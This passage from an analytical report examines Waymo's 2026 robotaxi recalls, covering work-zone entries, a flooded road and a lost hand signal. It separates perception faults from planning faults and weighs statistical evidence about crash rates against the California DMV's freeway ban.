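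The June and November recalls are better evidence of an incomplete repair than the school-bus figures, because they concern nearly the same behaviour. Waymo's cars made 13 recorded entries in about five weeks in spring and 11 in about six weeks in autumn, but these counts do not establish whether the repair helped, because the number of work zones the cars passed correctly may have been very different in the two periods. On 20 November, the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

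### Perception failures and planning failures

The flooded road is the clearest case in which perception was not the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to drive through, slowed down, and still drove in. The fault was in how the software responded to the detection, so training the detector on more images of floods would not have prevented this.

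Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. This kind of restriction can work before anyone fixes the software, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Waymo's analysis makes the crash behind the hand-signal recall easier to classify. Tiền Phong reports that the car recognised a traffic officer's signal to stop and obeyed it, but the software did not retain the instruction while passing traffic blocked the car's view of the officer. The failure was therefore in the memory that connects one camera image to the next. A test of single images would have missed it, because the car interpreted the signal correctly while the officer was visible.

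At least three of the five recalls thus involve hazards the software had recognised. The recalls cannot be used to estimate how often Waymo's perception fails, and a safety argument that covered only perception would have missed most of them. For work zones, however, it is unclear from the filing how many of the Bay Area entries came from failing to recognise the closure and how many from a wrong choice between hazards. Engineers need to know this because the two causes call for different repairs.

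### Which claim the crash rate answers

Waymo responded to the recalls by claiming that its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduces crashes with injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company also described the November recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology.

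For the places and period that the data cover, the injury-crash rate is good evidence against the claim that these cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers. If failure modes nobody foresaw had been causing many injuries, the rate would be higher.

The DMV made the narrower claim that the cars keep driving into places where people are working, which an average over hundreds of millions of miles cannot refute. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries, so they add nothing to its injury-crash rate. Even if those entries were independent trials, 11 without a collision would be compatible with a collision probability of up to 24% per entry. Most of the miles behind Waymo's crash rate also probably come from slower streets, because it launched freeway service only in 2025.

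A growing fleet can have more unforeseen failures each year even if its failure rate per mile is low. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. At 50 million miles per quarter, a failure that occurs once in 100 million miles appears about twice a year. With ten times as many cars, it would appear about 20 times a year, so engineers would find it sooner, but more people would be exposed to it before it was fixed.

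The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect work zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them. For work zones, Waymo could count how many its cars pass without entering. By the 3/n rule, if they passed 3,000 different work zones without entering any, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that they enter at most one in 1,000. Fifty cars passing the same cones on the same night would count as roughly one trial. Waymo would also need a reason to believe the result still held after the next software release.
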